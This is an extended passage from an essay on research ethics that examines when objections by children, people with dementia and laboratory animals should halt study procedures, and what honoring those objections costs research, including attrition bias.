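The exception is hard to apply to randomized trials, because researchers usually run them when they don't know which treatment is better. If good evidence showed that the drug was Maya's best option, it would be hard to justify giving half the children something else. Without that evidence, overriding her objection is harder to justify. CIOMS's 2016 condition for adults adds to the problem, because researchers may have little left to learn from a trial of a treatment with a demonstrated benefit.

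This problem does not affect every trial. Researchers may know, for example, that a drug is better than no treatment but not which of two doses is better. For other trials, defenders of the view can reply that ordinary medicine also relies on uncertain evidence, and that parents may overrule a child's objection to a treatment that is her best chance, even if it will probably fail.

The chance that a participant will benefit from joining a trial may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose Maya, a child, has a 20 percent chance of survival with existing care. Her doctors think a trial drug has a one in two chance of working, and that if it works, it would raise her chance of survival to 40 percent. Half the children in the trial get the drug in addition to existing care. Joining would improve her chance by 20 × ½ × ½, or 5 percentage points. Many parents would put a child through a lot for that.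 But if the drug only relieved itching, and the numbers were the same, an extra one in twenty chance of relief wouldn't justify holding down a screaming child every week.

Placebos make it harder to justify overriding a child's objection by appeal to expected benefit. If half of the children get salt water instead of the drug, half of those whom nurses hold down cannot benefit from the injection. Defenders can say that families must accept the possibility of a placebo to get a chance at the drug, and that is fair when the parents sign the form. It is less persuasive at the twentieth injection, when a child in the placebo group no longer has that chance. Researchers could leave out the placebo injections, but then everyone would know who was getting the drug, which could bias some results. Survival is harder to bias than a report of itching, so a board that expects young children to resist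 has good reason to ask whether a trial like Maya's needs placebo injections.

### Who judges the benefit

The exception depends on an estimate of the drug's promise, and the people who make that estimate may want the trial to succeed. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) discusses the *therapeutic misconception*, the belief that the purpose of research is treatment, and notes that investigators as well as patients can lose sight of the difference between research and treatment. A reviewer of the report observed that protocols don't always separate the benefits of treating a disease from those of the intervention being tested. A protocol for Maya's trial might therefore list benefits of existing leukemia care as benefits of the new drug.

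It is hard for parents to correct such mistakes. The Institute cites an analysis showing that one hospital's research forms for parents required the reading level of a college graduate. The legal scholar Nancy King has argued that consent forms for early-stage studies should state that researchers expect no benefit, unless the researchers can make a good case for one.

Maya's parents might also think she would do better in any trial because the staff would watch her more closely. But a 2004 review that the Institute cites found too little data to conclude that cancer patients in trials do better than those outside them. The results for childhood cancer were more favorable, but the data had serious weaknesses.

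Trials can also make care less flexible, because random assignment and blinding limit how far doctors can adapt treatment to a particular patient. If Maya's drug were on the market, her doctor might give it less often because she hated it, but a trial protocol may not allow that. This weakens the comparison with ordinary care, even for the injection.

This shows that the investigator shouldn't be the one to decide whether the expected benefit outweighs an objection, even if it sometimes does. CIOMS's 2016 requirement that the treating physician agree helps only if the physician isn't also running the trial. Committee approval, as in the 2002 guidelines, would add an outside check, and there is no obvious reason not to require both.

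### The harm of using force

If the trial lasts six months, Maya will have 26 weekly injections. Holding her down once might leave a bad memory, but doing it every week could make her dread a hospital she may need for years. A frail adult could also get hurt in the struggle. Anyone weighing the benefit against the burden has to count these harms.

Defenders can accept this and require staff to try everything else first, such as numbing cream, a different nurse, or a version of the drug that Maya can swallow. The Institute of Medicine considers it reasonable, with the parents' agreement, to approach a young child again after she has said no, because tiredness and irritability can affect her decision. Returning once after a nap seems harmless, but returning for the fifth time in an afternoon is just a way of wearing her down. Sedation would prevent the struggle but wouldn't resolve the objection,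 since Maya could object to being sedated too.

In its 2002 guidelines, CIOMS considered the case of a child with a probably fatal illness who refuses to continue a distressing intervention while her parents press the investigator to persist. CIOMS allowed the investigator to continue despite her refusal if the intervention might preserve or prolong her life and there was no acceptable alternative, provided that the investigator first sought the ethics committee's approval.

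Suppose a thirteen-year-old has been through three rounds of experimental chemotherapy and wants to go home. A fourth round might give her two more months, mostly in the hospital. She knows better than her parents what those months would be like, and whether they would benefit her depends partly on whether she wants them. The expected benefit therefore can't be estimated without considering her refusal.

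## How observers tell objection from symptoms and passing discomfort

Many people with dementia can no longer refuse as clearly as the thirteen-year-old, who can say that she wants to go home, so someone else has to work out from their behavior whether they are refusing. Suppose the mother gets up halfway through a photograph session and walks out without a word. She may want to leave the study, but she may also be hungry, need the toilet, dislike this researcher, or be restless, as she is most afternoons around four.

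A researcher who treats every exit as a refusal will lose participants who left only because they wanted lunch. But if he waits for the mother to say that she no longer wishes to take part, he may keep showing her albums for weeks while she tries to get away from him.

Behavior like hers is common. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* (Ames, To and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 60 percent of older people with dementia in hospital have symptoms such as agitation, anxiety or aggression. The physician David Lussier told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that patients with cognitive disorders "often resist everything," including baths, getting dressed and brushing their teeth. He was talking about care, and he doubted that such resistance amounts to refusing treatment. A man who resists brushing his teeth every morning may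 resist a blood pressure cuff for the same reason.

A man with dementia who becomes agitated when a researcher puts a cuff on him may be objecting to it. Dementia may have made him easily frightened, but the cuff is what is frightening him. Agitation can be both a symptom and an objection, so a medical explanation for his behavior doesn't settle whether he is objecting. It is more useful to ask whether something about the study is upsetting him. A fact sheet from the British Geriatrics Society tells researchers to stop procedures that cause distress, and to distinguish distress they directly cause from the general distress that is common in severe dementia.

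Observers can't tell objection from symptoms or passing discomfort with a list of warning signs alone. Dalpé and colleagues report that Canada's research guidelines define distress as signs of anxiety, depression, embarrassment or an acute stress reaction. Anxiety and depression are common in dementia even outside research, so seeing them doesn't necessarily mean a participant is objecting to the study.

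### What Black and colleagues recommend

Largent and colleagues take much of their advice on objection from the 2010 study by Black and colleagues, and Jason Karlawish belongs to both teams. Black's team interviewed 40 experts on dementia and research ethics, dementia researchers, and caregivers and advocates, some individually and some in focus groups. The team based its recommendations on an analysis of the transcripts.

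They recommend defining both assent and objection broadly, because a person may show what she wants through words, behavior or emotion. Assent also requires at least minimal understanding and the ability to indicate a meaningful choice. The mother's outstretched arm would count as assent only if she had some idea why she was holding it out.

On their account, an objection is binding if it is unequivocal or if it continues after an effort to relieve the person's concerns or distress. If the mother says "No, leave me alone," her objection is unequivocal, and the nurse should not move the chair and try again. The test of persistence is for behavior that could mean several things, such as walking out of the room.

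Black and colleagues would apply the same standards whatever the study's risks and potential benefits, which leaves little room for the direct-benefit exception that Largent and colleagues accept. Black and colleagues also hold that researchers need not exclude a person just because that person can neither assent nor object, so a sedated patient could take part with a surrogate's consent.

This last recommendation is hard to combine with the advice to leave out people whose response remains ambiguous. Suppose a woman stares at the wall when the nurse asks about a blood sample. If she is unable to respond, her daughter's consent may be enough to enroll her, but if she is able to respond and her answer is unclear, she should typically be left out. The nurse may have no way of telling whether she is able to respond.

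Persistence is also an imperfect test. It helps observers identify passing discomfort from causes such as a cold room or a full bladder, but it doesn't distinguish objection from chronic symptoms, which also persist despite comforting. A man whose arthritis makes him groan whenever he sits will still groan after a nurse brings him a cushion. The test can also miss real objections, because a woman with a very short memory may object every week but never for more than a minute.

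The recommendations are a considered opinion about what researchers should do. The informants didn't watch participants and try to identify who was objecting, so the study doesn't show how often observers get it right. None of the three groups consisted of people with dementia, who might have had views about how others interpret their behavior.

### Resistance in two field studies

The Swedish study *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* followed two women with Alzheimer's whose caregivers found it hard to move them. The researchers filmed 23 transfers, such as getting a woman out of bed, before and after changing how the caregivers did them.

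When caregivers turned the first woman, who was 83, to fit the sling of a lift, she went rigid and cried out, and they felt that she was struggling against them. She had *paratonia*, a condition in which the muscles involuntarily resist when somebody else moves a limb, so her stiffness was at least partly a symptom rather than a refusal. But the researchers suspected that being moved without warning alarmed her and made the stiffness worse. Her signs of discomfort decreased once the caregivers prepared her and gave her clear instructions before each move. She seems to have had a reasonable complaint about how she was moved, as well as an involuntary symptom.

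The second woman, 78, either grabbed the toilet handles and wouldn't sit down or walked away. She was strong and steady enough to sit. The researchers suspected that she didn't understand what the caregivers wanted, perhaps partly because she seldom wore her glasses in the morning. Her results varied too much before and after the change to confirm this. Still, an observer who saw only the grabbing would have learned little about what she was resisting.

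The explanation drew on the medical record, the caregivers' accounts and repeated films, so a careful observer may need to know a great deal. The study included two women and had no comparison group, so it can't establish how common such cases are.

In a study by Ames and colleagues on a 12-bed dementia ward in Australia, an assistant invited patients to try a virtual reality headset, a weighted doll with a beating heart, or a game projected onto a table. The assistant looked for assent or objection in the patients' words, faces and posture. Patients accepted on 182 of 195 occasions (93 percent).

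The assistant also rated their behavior. Patients averaged 4.7 to 4.9 for fear or anxiety in the five minutes before a session, on a scale where 5 means "nearly all the time." During the sessions, the averages fell to between 1.1 and 1.2. If these ratings are roughly right, a researcher who treated any visible fear as an objection would have turned away nearly everyone on the ward, including people who calmed down as soon as the activity started. The important sign seems to be whether a person gets better or worse when the study begins.

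The 93 percent is less informative because ward staff had already chosen the patients they thought suitable, and the researchers recorded data by session, not by patient. The 13 refusals could have come from one patient or from 13. Some headset sessions lasted only two minutes, which may mean that the film was short or that the patient wanted to stop.

### Whether observers agree

A test for objection should be *reliable*, so that two observers who watch the same behavior reach the same verdict, and *valid*, so that the verdict is correct. According to Grantome's summary of the grant for Black and colleagues' work, no study had yet reported the reliability or validity of standards for assent and objection. No study appears to have measured agreement between observers on objection since then.

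The closest evidence comes from scales for related behavior. The Swedish researchers used a 17-item scale of how a transfer goes. In an earlier test of that scale, raters disagreed considerably on some items. Agreement between them ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 depending on the item, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the same rater scored a transfer twice, agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.92.

Another scale in the study lists 13 ways of resisting care, including pulling away, clenching the mouth and saying no. Raters agree well on this scale, but it doesn't measure why a person resists, and it is much easier to agree that a woman pulled her arm away than to agree on why she did.

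It can even be unclear what happened. At the start of the study, the 83-year-old scored zero for resistance on this second scale, although her caregivers felt that she was struggling and she showed marked discomfort on the first scale. The second scale's list includes screaming and grabbing objects, and the researchers describe her doing both. Perhaps the raters put these down to alarm or reflex. In a research study, a nurse relying on the second scale would have carried on, while one relying on the first would probably have stopped.

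### A sequence for unclear cases

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for telling objection from symptoms, but the published advice can be combined into one that a researcher could use:

1. Record how the person normally behaves and how she says no.
2. Decide in advance which signs will stop the procedure.
3. Stop when one of them appears.
4. Look for causes that have nothing to do with the study, and remove them.
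5. Offer the procedure again without pressure.
6. If the person still resists, or nobody can tell what she wants, treat it as an objection.

For the mother's photograph sessions, the researcher would begin by talking to her daughter and the care staff. Leaving a session after ten minutes is weak evidence of objection if the mother leaves most meals that soon, but much stronger evidence if she usually sits contentedly for an hour. Her daughter may also know that her mother never says no to a visitor and instead folds her hands and looks at the door.

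Deciding in advance which signs count as objection makes it harder for the researcher to dismiss them later. *Ethics Guideline Development for Neuroscience Research involving Patients with Mental Illness* (Takimoto and Shimanouchi, 2023) describes Japanese guidelines under which researchers should presume a wish to refuse from simple gestures and facial expressions when participants have trouble speaking. The guidelines also suggest giving participants a button to report itching or pain from a device attached to the body. A button could help in a scanner, where nobody can see the participant's face, but only if the participant remembers what it is for.

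The researcher should stop before working out what is wrong, even when he is fairly sure he is seeing a symptom, because any harm from delay falls on the participant. Takimoto and Shimanouchi point out that taking blood usually carries minimal risk but may carry more when a patient is agitated, since the needle could make her condition worse. A nurse who is certain that the patient's agitation has nothing to do with the study therefore still has a reason to stop the blood draw.

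Then the nurse can check for pain, hunger, noise, missing glasses or a need for the toilet. Largent and colleagues advise against assessing capacity in the late afternoon or evening, when symptoms of dementia can get worse. Blood draws should avoid those hours for the same reason. The nurse should relieve discomfort without adding inducements, so if the mother is hungry, she should get a sandwich whether or not she comes back to the table.

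The Alzheimer's Society's *Consent and capacity of people with dementia* advises that asking again may or may not be appropriate, depending on the situation. A researcher who does ask again should make it easy to refuse, for example by asking "Would you like to look at the photographs or stay here?" rather than saying "There's only one page left."

*Informed Consent for Dementia Research* analyzed recordings of enrollment visits with 46 potential participants and their surrogates in six dementia studies. Investigators were more likely to seek assent without explicitly asking for it, for example by asking whether the explanation was straightforward. A participant who answers yes has agreed only that the explanation was straightforward, and hasn't had an obvious chance to refuse to take part.

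If the mother walks out again, the session is over. She may still be willing to come next week, and Takimoto and Shimanouchi recommend confirming a participant's willingness before each test because it can change between visits. But the researcher should write down what happened each time. If she forgets her refusals, a new researcher with no notes would take the fifth one for the first.

Notes also help with less obvious signs. Largent and colleagues suggest reassessing capacity when a participant in a long study starts having difficulty scheduling or completing procedures. That is sensible, but someone who keeps missing appointments may simply not want to come.

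This sequence is for behavior that is hard to read. After an unequivocal no, the nurse doesn't need to go looking for a sandwich.

### Dutch codes on resistance

In the Netherlands, researchers must withdraw participants who object, according to *Codes of Conduct for Objections* from the CCMO, the country's central committee on research with human subjects. The CCMO lists separate codes for minors, people with intellectual disabilities and older patients who lack capacity. The code for older patients is the *Code of conduct relating to the expression of objection* (2002).

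The code on intellectual disability, CCMO's *Gedragscode Verzet bij mensen met een verstandelijke handicap* (1999), recognizes that other people will sometimes have to judge whether a participant's behavior expresses resistance to this study in this form. A man who fights his toothbrush every morning isn't necessarily resisting the study when he fights a blood pressure cuff. To find out, observers would naturally compare his behavior with what he does on other days. The resistance has to be aimed at something in particular, as with the CIOMS idea of a deliberate objection.

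If the people interpreting a participant's behavior conclude that it is resistance, or disagree about whether it is, the study can't go ahead with that person. This is a good way of dealing with unreliable judgments, because the participant doesn't have to prove that he meant to object. Adding interpreters makes his exclusion more likely, since one person's doubt is enough to keep him out.

The code also excludes a person if those who know him expect him to resist. That could spare him a frightening first attempt, but expectations can be wrong. In the Australian study, 19 percent of sessions were with patients in the most severe category of symptoms, which can include physical violence. Staff who expected those patients to become violent might have kept them from an activity they enjoyed, judging by the ratings.

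According to the CCMO, Dutch rules require the parents' consent form to state that consent to the rest of the study lapses automatically if the child resists. This avoids having to weigh the parents' wishes against the child's, but someone must first decide whether the child is resisting.

Dutch law on compulsory care leaves more to the professional's judgment. According to training slides from Dwang in de zorg, the relevant act doesn't define resistance, so care professionals must infer it from the client's behavior, condition, personality and life history, and be able to defend their conclusion if someone reviews it. These rules also depend on knowing the person, though they govern care rather than research.

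### What the two errors cost

Suppose 100 people without capacity take part in a study and 10 of them object to a procedure. Signs such as pulling away appear in 9 of those 10, and in 18 of the 90 who don't object. If observers treated every such sign as an objection, they would be right about only a third of the 27 people who show signs.

Suppose the nurse stops the procedure for all 27, makes them comfortable and offers it again. The signs persist in 8 of the objectors and 6 of the others.

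| | Exclude at any sign | Exclude if signs persist after comfort |
|---|---|---|
| People excluded | 27 | 14 |
| Of these, people who object | 9 (33%) | 8 (57%) |
| Willing people excluded | 18 | 6 |
| Objectors missed | 1 | 2 |

Waiting to see whether signs persist lets 12 more willing people take part, but puts one more unwilling person through the procedure. Waiting is therefore better only if wronging that person is less bad than excluding the 12.

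The answer depends on the procedure. For a photograph session, the second rule seems right, because the most a willing person loses by being excluded is a pleasant half hour, and the most an unwilling person suffers by being included is a dull one. If a lumbar puncture doesn't benefit the participant, a willing person loses little by being excluded, but an unwilling person who is included goes through something painful and frightening that she tried to prevent. It would take far more than 12 inclusions to make up for that. But if the procedure might treat the participant, excluding a willing person could deny her a chance of getting better. Each exclusion also leaves the study with less data.

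The second rule misses two objectors. One never showed any sign, so no rule based on watching could have helped her, though asking her whether she minded might have. The other showed signs that stopped while the nurse was comforting her, possibly because she had given up. A woman too tired to keep pulling away looks much like one who has calmed down, so the nurse should look for some sign of willingness before starting again.

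How likely a sign is to indicate objection also depends on how many people object. If 40 of the 100 objected, and signs appeared at the same rates, 36 objectors and 12 others would pull away, so three quarters of the people pulling away would be objecting. Researchers should therefore take ambiguous signs more seriously in a study of something most people dislike.

Real figures would be hard to get, because the example depends on knowing who is objecting. When people can no longer explain themselves, the only evidence is the behavior that the test is used to interpret. Researchers could at least measure how often a relative, a nurse and a stranger agree about the same video, but agreement wouldn't prove that any of them were right.

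### Who should judge

In the study by Ames and colleagues, the assistant who judged whether patients assented also ran the sessions and rated how well they went. The project had hired the assistant partly to demonstrate the technologies' benefits and increase their use. There is no evidence that the assistant misread anyone, but without a second observer, the study cannot show whether the 93 percent acceptance rate came from willing patients or from an encouraging assistant who was slow to notice reluctance.

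Researchers normally make these judgments. Dobson's guide for the British Psychological Society, *Conducting research with people not having the capacity to consent* (2008), has the researcher judge the quality of a participant's decision, whether the participant agrees or refuses. Dementia Researcher's *Dementia Research Ethics Resource* (2024) advises researchers to reflect on their own biases and cultural sensitivity when they interpret signs of assent and objection. That can't hurt, but a researcher who urgently needs another participant may reflect sincerely and still see a passing mood where others would see a refusal.

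Other observers have drawbacks too. A daughter knows her mother's habits but may hope that the study will help. *Alternative Decision-Makers' Perspectives on Assent and Dissent for Dementia Research* (Overton, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2013), which reports interviews with surrogates, notes that little research exists on how relatives think about objection. Care staff see the mother every day, but they also wash and dress people who protest, and may no longer notice some protests. An outsider has no stake in the study but doesn't know what a gesture such as folded hands means when she makes it.

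*The Impact of Implementing a Namaste Care Intervention in UK Care Homes*, a study of a program for people with advanced dementia, separated some of these roles. None of the participants had capacity, so the researchers consulted relatives or others who knew each participant well and were independent of the care and research teams. They also took account of the participant's own words and behavior throughout the study. This matters because a consultee who gives advice at the start may not be there weeks later when the participant turns away to face the wall.

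A researcher has a stake in continuing the session, so if he thinks a participant is objecting, he is probably right and should be able to stop without asking anyone. His judgment that she isn't objecting needs checking, because the same stake could bias it. A fair rule would let anyone in the room stop a procedure, but require someone who knows the participant and has no stake in the study to agree before it resumes. For a photograph session, that could be a care assistant she likes, provided the assistant feels free to disagree with the researcher.

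## What ending participation costs the research

Each time a researcher stops for an objection, the study loses anything from one blood sample to a whole participant. Critics of strict rules worry less about the losses themselves than that researchers will avoid them by excluding people who are likely to object. A team that expects a third of its participants with dementia to leave can enroll nobody with dementia. Doctors then have to treat patients with dementia using drugs tested only on people who could sign a consent form, so the rule worsens the care of the patients it was meant to protect.

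Shepherd calls the result "evidence biased" medicine. Her example is Down's syndrome, which greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and may change how people respond to drugs for it. Doctors also prescribe antipsychotics and anticonvulsants to people who may lack capacity, although researchers know little about how some of these drugs affect them. She cites the bioethicist Loretta Kopelman's charge that routinely excluding vulnerable groups amounts to "protecting them to death."

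But Shepherd mainly blames uncertainty about the UK's two sets of rules, not the loss of participants who object. She wants the two sets to have more similar provisions on objection. Lawmakers could do that either by weakening the veto in the Mental Capacity Act or by extending it to drug trials.

### How often trials exclude people without capacity

Exclusion is common, though the figures vary by field and counting method. *Improving the inclusion of an under-served group in trials* (Shepherd, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that one in three patients with a hip fracture has cognitive impairment, and that these patients are much more likely to die after surgery. Yet eight in ten trials of hip fracture treatment exclude or ignore them.

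*Inclusion of under-served groups in trials* (Burrow, Carr and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of an Oxford unit that runs trials in general practice. Of the unit's 19 trials approved between 2017 and 2023, 14 excluded everyone without the capacity to consent. The audit did not assess which exclusions were necessary, and one unit can't represent the whole country.

The largest recent count is lower. *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?* (Kargodorian, Christidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 685 trials and found that 119, or 17 percent, excluded people over their capacity to consent. About a quarter of the drug trials did. Almost none of the registry entries specified how researchers would assess capacity, so a researcher could apparently exclude someone based only on an impression. The count leaves out trials restricted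 to people aged 55 and over, so it is a poor guide to dementia research. The paper also cites a review in which 61 percent of trials from 2010 to 2020 explicitly excluded people with cognitive impairment, often when minor design changes could have avoided the exclusion.

### Why researchers exclude them

None of these figures shows that fear of objection caused the exclusions. *Unpacking the 'black box of horrendousness'* (Shepherd, Hood and Wood, 2022) reports interviews with 26 UK researchers and health professionals about what makes these trials difficult. The interviewees described laws that differ between drug trials and other research and between England and Scotland, and a fear of getting consent from the wrong person. They said that ethics committees gave them contradictory and sometimes mistaken advice, and that care staff turned researchers away on behalf of patients nobody had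 asked. One trial manager had prepared ten or twelve information sheets where a simpler trial might need two. Many standard questionnaires don't work for people with cognitive impairment. Funders and managers still expected the teams to recruit at the usual speed.

Participants' objections do not appear in the study's summary of barriers. Interviews with 26 people, most of whom had chosen to work on such trials, can't rule out that objections sometimes deter people. But if losing participants to objection were a leading reason for exclusion, an interviewee would probably have raised it.

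*Lost Voices in Research*, a legal article on the Mental Capacity Act, says the Act may have a "chilling effect" because its research provisions don't make clear which studies they cover or how responsibility is divided among researchers, consultees and committees. Lawmakers could fix both problems without changing a participant's right to object.

Studies also lose many potential participants between the invitation and the first day. In *Feasibility and efficacy of a multi-factorial intervention to prevent falls*, a trial in care homes, 35 percent of the residents who had capacity declined to take part. For residents without capacity, relatives and friends acting as consultees declined in 53 percent of cases, and nominated consultees in 59 percent. *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life*, a much larger care home study, enrolled 1,489 of the 2,825 residents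 approached. Refusal was the most common reason for not taking part, but another major reason was that care staff did not reach a family consultee. A weaker rule on objection would not bring in any of the residents whose consultee declined or was never reached.

### How many participants leave because they object

Few studies report how many participants without capacity objected, or how many the researchers withdrew as a result. They usually report how many participants died, how many moved, and a small number lost for other reasons.

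*Impact of Music Interventions on Depression in Care Home Residents with Dementia* followed 192 residents for six months. In that time, 22 died, 17 left their care homes, two became too unwell to continue and four withdrew. Even if all four withdrew because they objected, the trial lost about 2 percent of its participants to objection. In *A personhood and citizenship training workshop for care home staff*, 38 of the 40 residents joined through consultees. Four were missing at follow-up because one was receiving palliative care and three had moved.

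These numbers are only partly reassuring, because the studies involved music and staff training, which residents find pleasant or barely notice. A study that needed repeated lumbar punctures might lose far more people. A low count could also mean that researchers overlooked objections or talked people out of them. Other reports are too vague to show how many people objected. *Mortality in nursing home residents* followed nearly 700 Norwegian residents for three years, during which 59 percent died and 13 percent dropped out "for various reasons", which could include both moving away and objecting to the study.

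Some reports are more informative. *A dyadic advance care planning intervention for people with early-stage dementia* records that the questionnaires annoyed two participants and that two found questions about the end of life distressing, particularly around Lunar New Year. These participants may well have had capacity, but such notes would be just as useful in studies of people who lack it. The protocol for a Dutch trial, *Effectiveness of Physio Acoustic Sound (PAS) therapy in demented nursing home residents*, at least defines what counts as an objection. A resident leaves the trial if he resists the special mattress or the wrist monitor more than he usually resists changes in routine.

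Infant research shows how large the losses can be, because babies often resist and many researchers record how many they lose. *Limiting data loss in infant EEG* (van der Velde and Junge, 2020) examines recordings of brain activity from babies wearing a cap of electrodes. In one task, 301 of 1,278 five-month-olds, nearly a quarter, yielded too little data because of "fussiness", which included crying and refusing the cap but also tiredness and inattention. Across 149 earlier articles on one type of EEG study, the average loss from all causes was 49 percent. Such losses leave many infant studies too small to support firm conclusions. Researchers have still continued to study babies, and have worked to reduce the losses.

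### How departures can bias a result

Researchers can recruit more people to make up for the precision lost when participants leave at random, but if a particular kind of person tends to leave, the result can be wrong no matter how many they recruit.

Suppose 100 people with dementia join a study that measures agitation on a scale where higher scores are worse, and 30 of them find a procedure distressing. These 30 are also more agitated, with a mean score of 20, compared with 12 for the other 70. The true mean for all 100 is (30 × 20 + 70 × 12) ÷ 100, or 14.4.

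If 24 of the 30 object and leave, the observed mean is (6 × 20 + 70 × 12) ÷ 76, or about 12.6. A reader would conclude that people with dementia are less agitated than they are. If the study had started with 1,000 people and the same proportions had left, the mean would still be 12.6.

In a trial that compares two groups, the error can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose each group starts with these 100 people and the drug does nothing for agitation, but it is given by painful injection while the placebo is a painless tablet. If 24 distressed people leave the drug group and nobody leaves the placebo group, the final score is 12.6 in the drug group and 14.4 in the placebo group. The drug appears to have lowered agitation by almost two points, but the scores differ only because the injections drove away the most agitated patients.

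It is less certain whether real departures follow this pattern. Van der Velde and Junge cite a finding that infants with a more negative temperament are more likely to drop out, which suggests that the babies who remain are unusually easygoing. Seitz, Möwisch and Attig (2024), in *Attrition in a large‐scale habituation task administered at home*, report conflicting evidence on whether infants drop out systematically. In their own German sample, babies from poorer and less educated families were less likely to take part or to finish. Nobody seems to have done a comparable analysis of adults who lack decision-making capacity and object to taking part.

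Forcing the 24 participants who object to stay in the study would fill the gaps in the data, but fear could distort their scores. Excluding everyone with dementia would be worse for the research than letting these participants leave, because the 76 who remain still provide an estimate, though a biased one.

### Ways to lose less without overriding anyone

The simplest remedy is to give people less to object to. As with Maya's lumbar puncture, the nurse could take the mother's research sample when her doctor needs blood anyway. Shepherd and colleagues report that researchers in one study with care home residents replaced formal interviews with "in the moment conversations" about what residents thought and felt about the intervention. *Infants Need More Variety* found that showing babies a wider range of stimuli produced more data and fewer dropouts, contrary to the usual advice to keep things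 simple. In the agitation example, a gentler procedure that halved departures to 12 would raise the observed mean to 13.6.

Some objections come from confusion that researchers can plan for. *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* describes a 78-year-old man with Alzheimer's who forgets why he is there 15 minutes into an hour-long brain scan, presses the alarm and says he doesn't know what he is supposed to be doing. A team that expected this could divide the scan into short blocks, and between them remind him of its purpose and ask whether he wants to go on. If he doesn't, the data from the finished blocks may still be usable.

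Researchers can also let a person refuse one procedure and stay in the study. If the 24 people in the example refuse only a blood test, care staff can still rate their agitation, so the mean stays at 14.4 and only the blood results are incomplete. The music trial collected some measures from care staff, so it had those data for more residents than researchers could interview at six months. This option doesn't work for someone who wants to leave the study altogether.

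Trials also lose participants through lack of planning. Shepherd and colleagues note that researchers often withdraw people who lose capacity partway through a trial, unless the design allows for it. A current UK protocol, *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias (BCPPA plus)*, avoids this by having researchers turn to a consultee when a participant's capacity changes. Researchers still withdraw anyone who shows reluctance to join a focus group.

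### Keeping data from before the objection

If the mother gives blood in March and pulls her arm away in April, researchers can use the March sample without touching her again, and the law often permits them to use it. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, withdrawing consent does not affect the use of data researchers obtained with that consent. The Mental Capacity Act has no specific rule on this, and data protection law applies separately. *Lost Voices in Research* points out that consent is only one of the lawful grounds for processing research data, and that anonymous data fall outside data protection law.

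In emergency trials, staff often treat patients first and ask them afterwards for permission to keep their data. The research staff Shepherd and colleagues interviewed rarely met anyone who declined. This suggests that few patients object to the use of their data, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the procedures, which were over by the time anyone asked.

Researchers should not collect data while a participant is objecting, and letting them keep such data gives them an incentive to be slow to stop. Deleting the data removes that incentive. Keeping data from before the objection is easier to defend, provided that the surrogate or consultee knew at the start that researchers would keep them and the participant hasn't shown that she minds.

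### Correcting for the people who left

Earlier data also help statisticians estimate the missing scores. In the agitation example, six of the 30 distressed people stayed. If the researchers recorded who was distressed, they can count each of the six as five people, which restores the group to its original size. The weighted mean is (30 × 20 + 70 × 12) ÷ 100, or 14.4 again.

Weighting works only if the six who stayed resemble the 24 who left. Suppose the six were milder cases, with a mean of 16, and the 24 had a mean of 21. The true mean is still 14.4, but weighting now gives 13.2, which is closer than the uncorrected 12.3 but still too low. Another method, multiple imputation, fills in each missing score several times with plausible values and combines the results, so the final estimate reflects some of the uncertainty. It also relies on assumptions about the missing people. Researchers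 should therefore report how much the result changes if those who left were sicker than assumed.

All of this depends on recording who left and why. *An Online Database of Infant Functional Near InfraRed Spectroscopy Studies*, a review of another kind of infant brain research, found that 30 percent of studies did not report their participant losses. Studies of people without capacity should separately count objections to a procedure, withdrawals at the participant's wish, and withdrawals on a consultee's advice. This would take almost no effort and would show whether the critics' fear is justified.

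### Whether the costs justify a weaker rule

Participants who have capacity can also bias a study by leaving it. A woman with early Alzheimer's who still has capacity can leave a trial because the injections hurt, because the parking is bad, or without giving a reason. If the most agitated participants leave this way, the result is biased as much as it would be if they lacked capacity, yet nobody proposes forcing them to stay to prevent that.

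The damage to the study is the same in both cases, so it can't justify treating the two refusals differently. The direct-benefit exception doesn't depend on that damage either. Defenders of the capacity-based model can reply that the participant with capacity made a decision, while the mother only pulled her arm away, and that may explain why the first refusal has more authority.

A better argument for weakening the rule is that people with dementia as a group, including those who object, may be worse off if strict rules keep them out of research. This would matter a great deal if it were true, but the evidence so far suggests that they are kept out by confusing law, cost, gatekeepers and consultees who decline. Reformers could tackle those barriers first. Weakening the rule might even make recruitment harder, since a daughter may be less willing to agree to her mother taking part if she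 knows that a nurse can carry on while her mother struggles.

The rule will still make some studies impossible. If 90 out of 100 people with severe dementia fight a lumbar puncture, no statistical weighting will make the result reliable, and doctors will know less about severe dementia. Researchers face the same loss when too few competent adults will tolerate a procedure, and they must then find another way to answer the question or leave it unanswered.

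## Refusal by research animals

A laboratory rat doesn't know what research is, but it can struggle when a technician pushes a tube down its throat to give it a drug. If its struggling gives the technician any reason to stop, an objection can count even when the objector understands nothing about the study. Animals are therefore a clearer test of the capacity-based model than people with dementia, who may understand a little about the study.

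*Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics*, a review of the field, summarizes Richard Healey and Angie Pepper's argument that animals can't consent because consenting means waiving a right, which takes complex intentions they can't form. A rat that struggles isn't waiving a right, so this argument is no reason to think that it can't object.

### What an animal must be able to do

The philosopher Andrew Fenton borrowed the idea of animal objection from research with children. In *Can a Chimp Say "No"?* (2014), he argued that what scientists know about chimpanzees' welfare and behavior permits, and may require, a new view of the moral significance of their refusals. In an abstract for a 2016 panel listed by Dalhousie University, he likened such refusals to those of children who can't assent. In *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, Arnason (2020) thinks that nonhuman primates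 can object but, with the possible exception of great apes, can't assent.

*Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (Kantin and Wendler, 2015) distinguishes two reasons to respect an animal's preferences. Welfare-based reasons apply to all research animals, because an animal that struggles is probably suffering. Agency-based reasons apply only to animals for whom having some control over their lives matters, which Kantin and Wendler argue include at least chimpanzees.

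A chimpanzee that calmly turns its back on a touchscreen puzzle isn't suffering, so there is little welfare-based reason to let it stop, but there may be an agency-based one. Even then, its refusal isn't an absolute veto. According to *What Would Miffy Do?*, a paper on proxy consent for animals, Kantin and Wendler think a peaceful life with real choices can make up for small infringements of such an animal's preferences.

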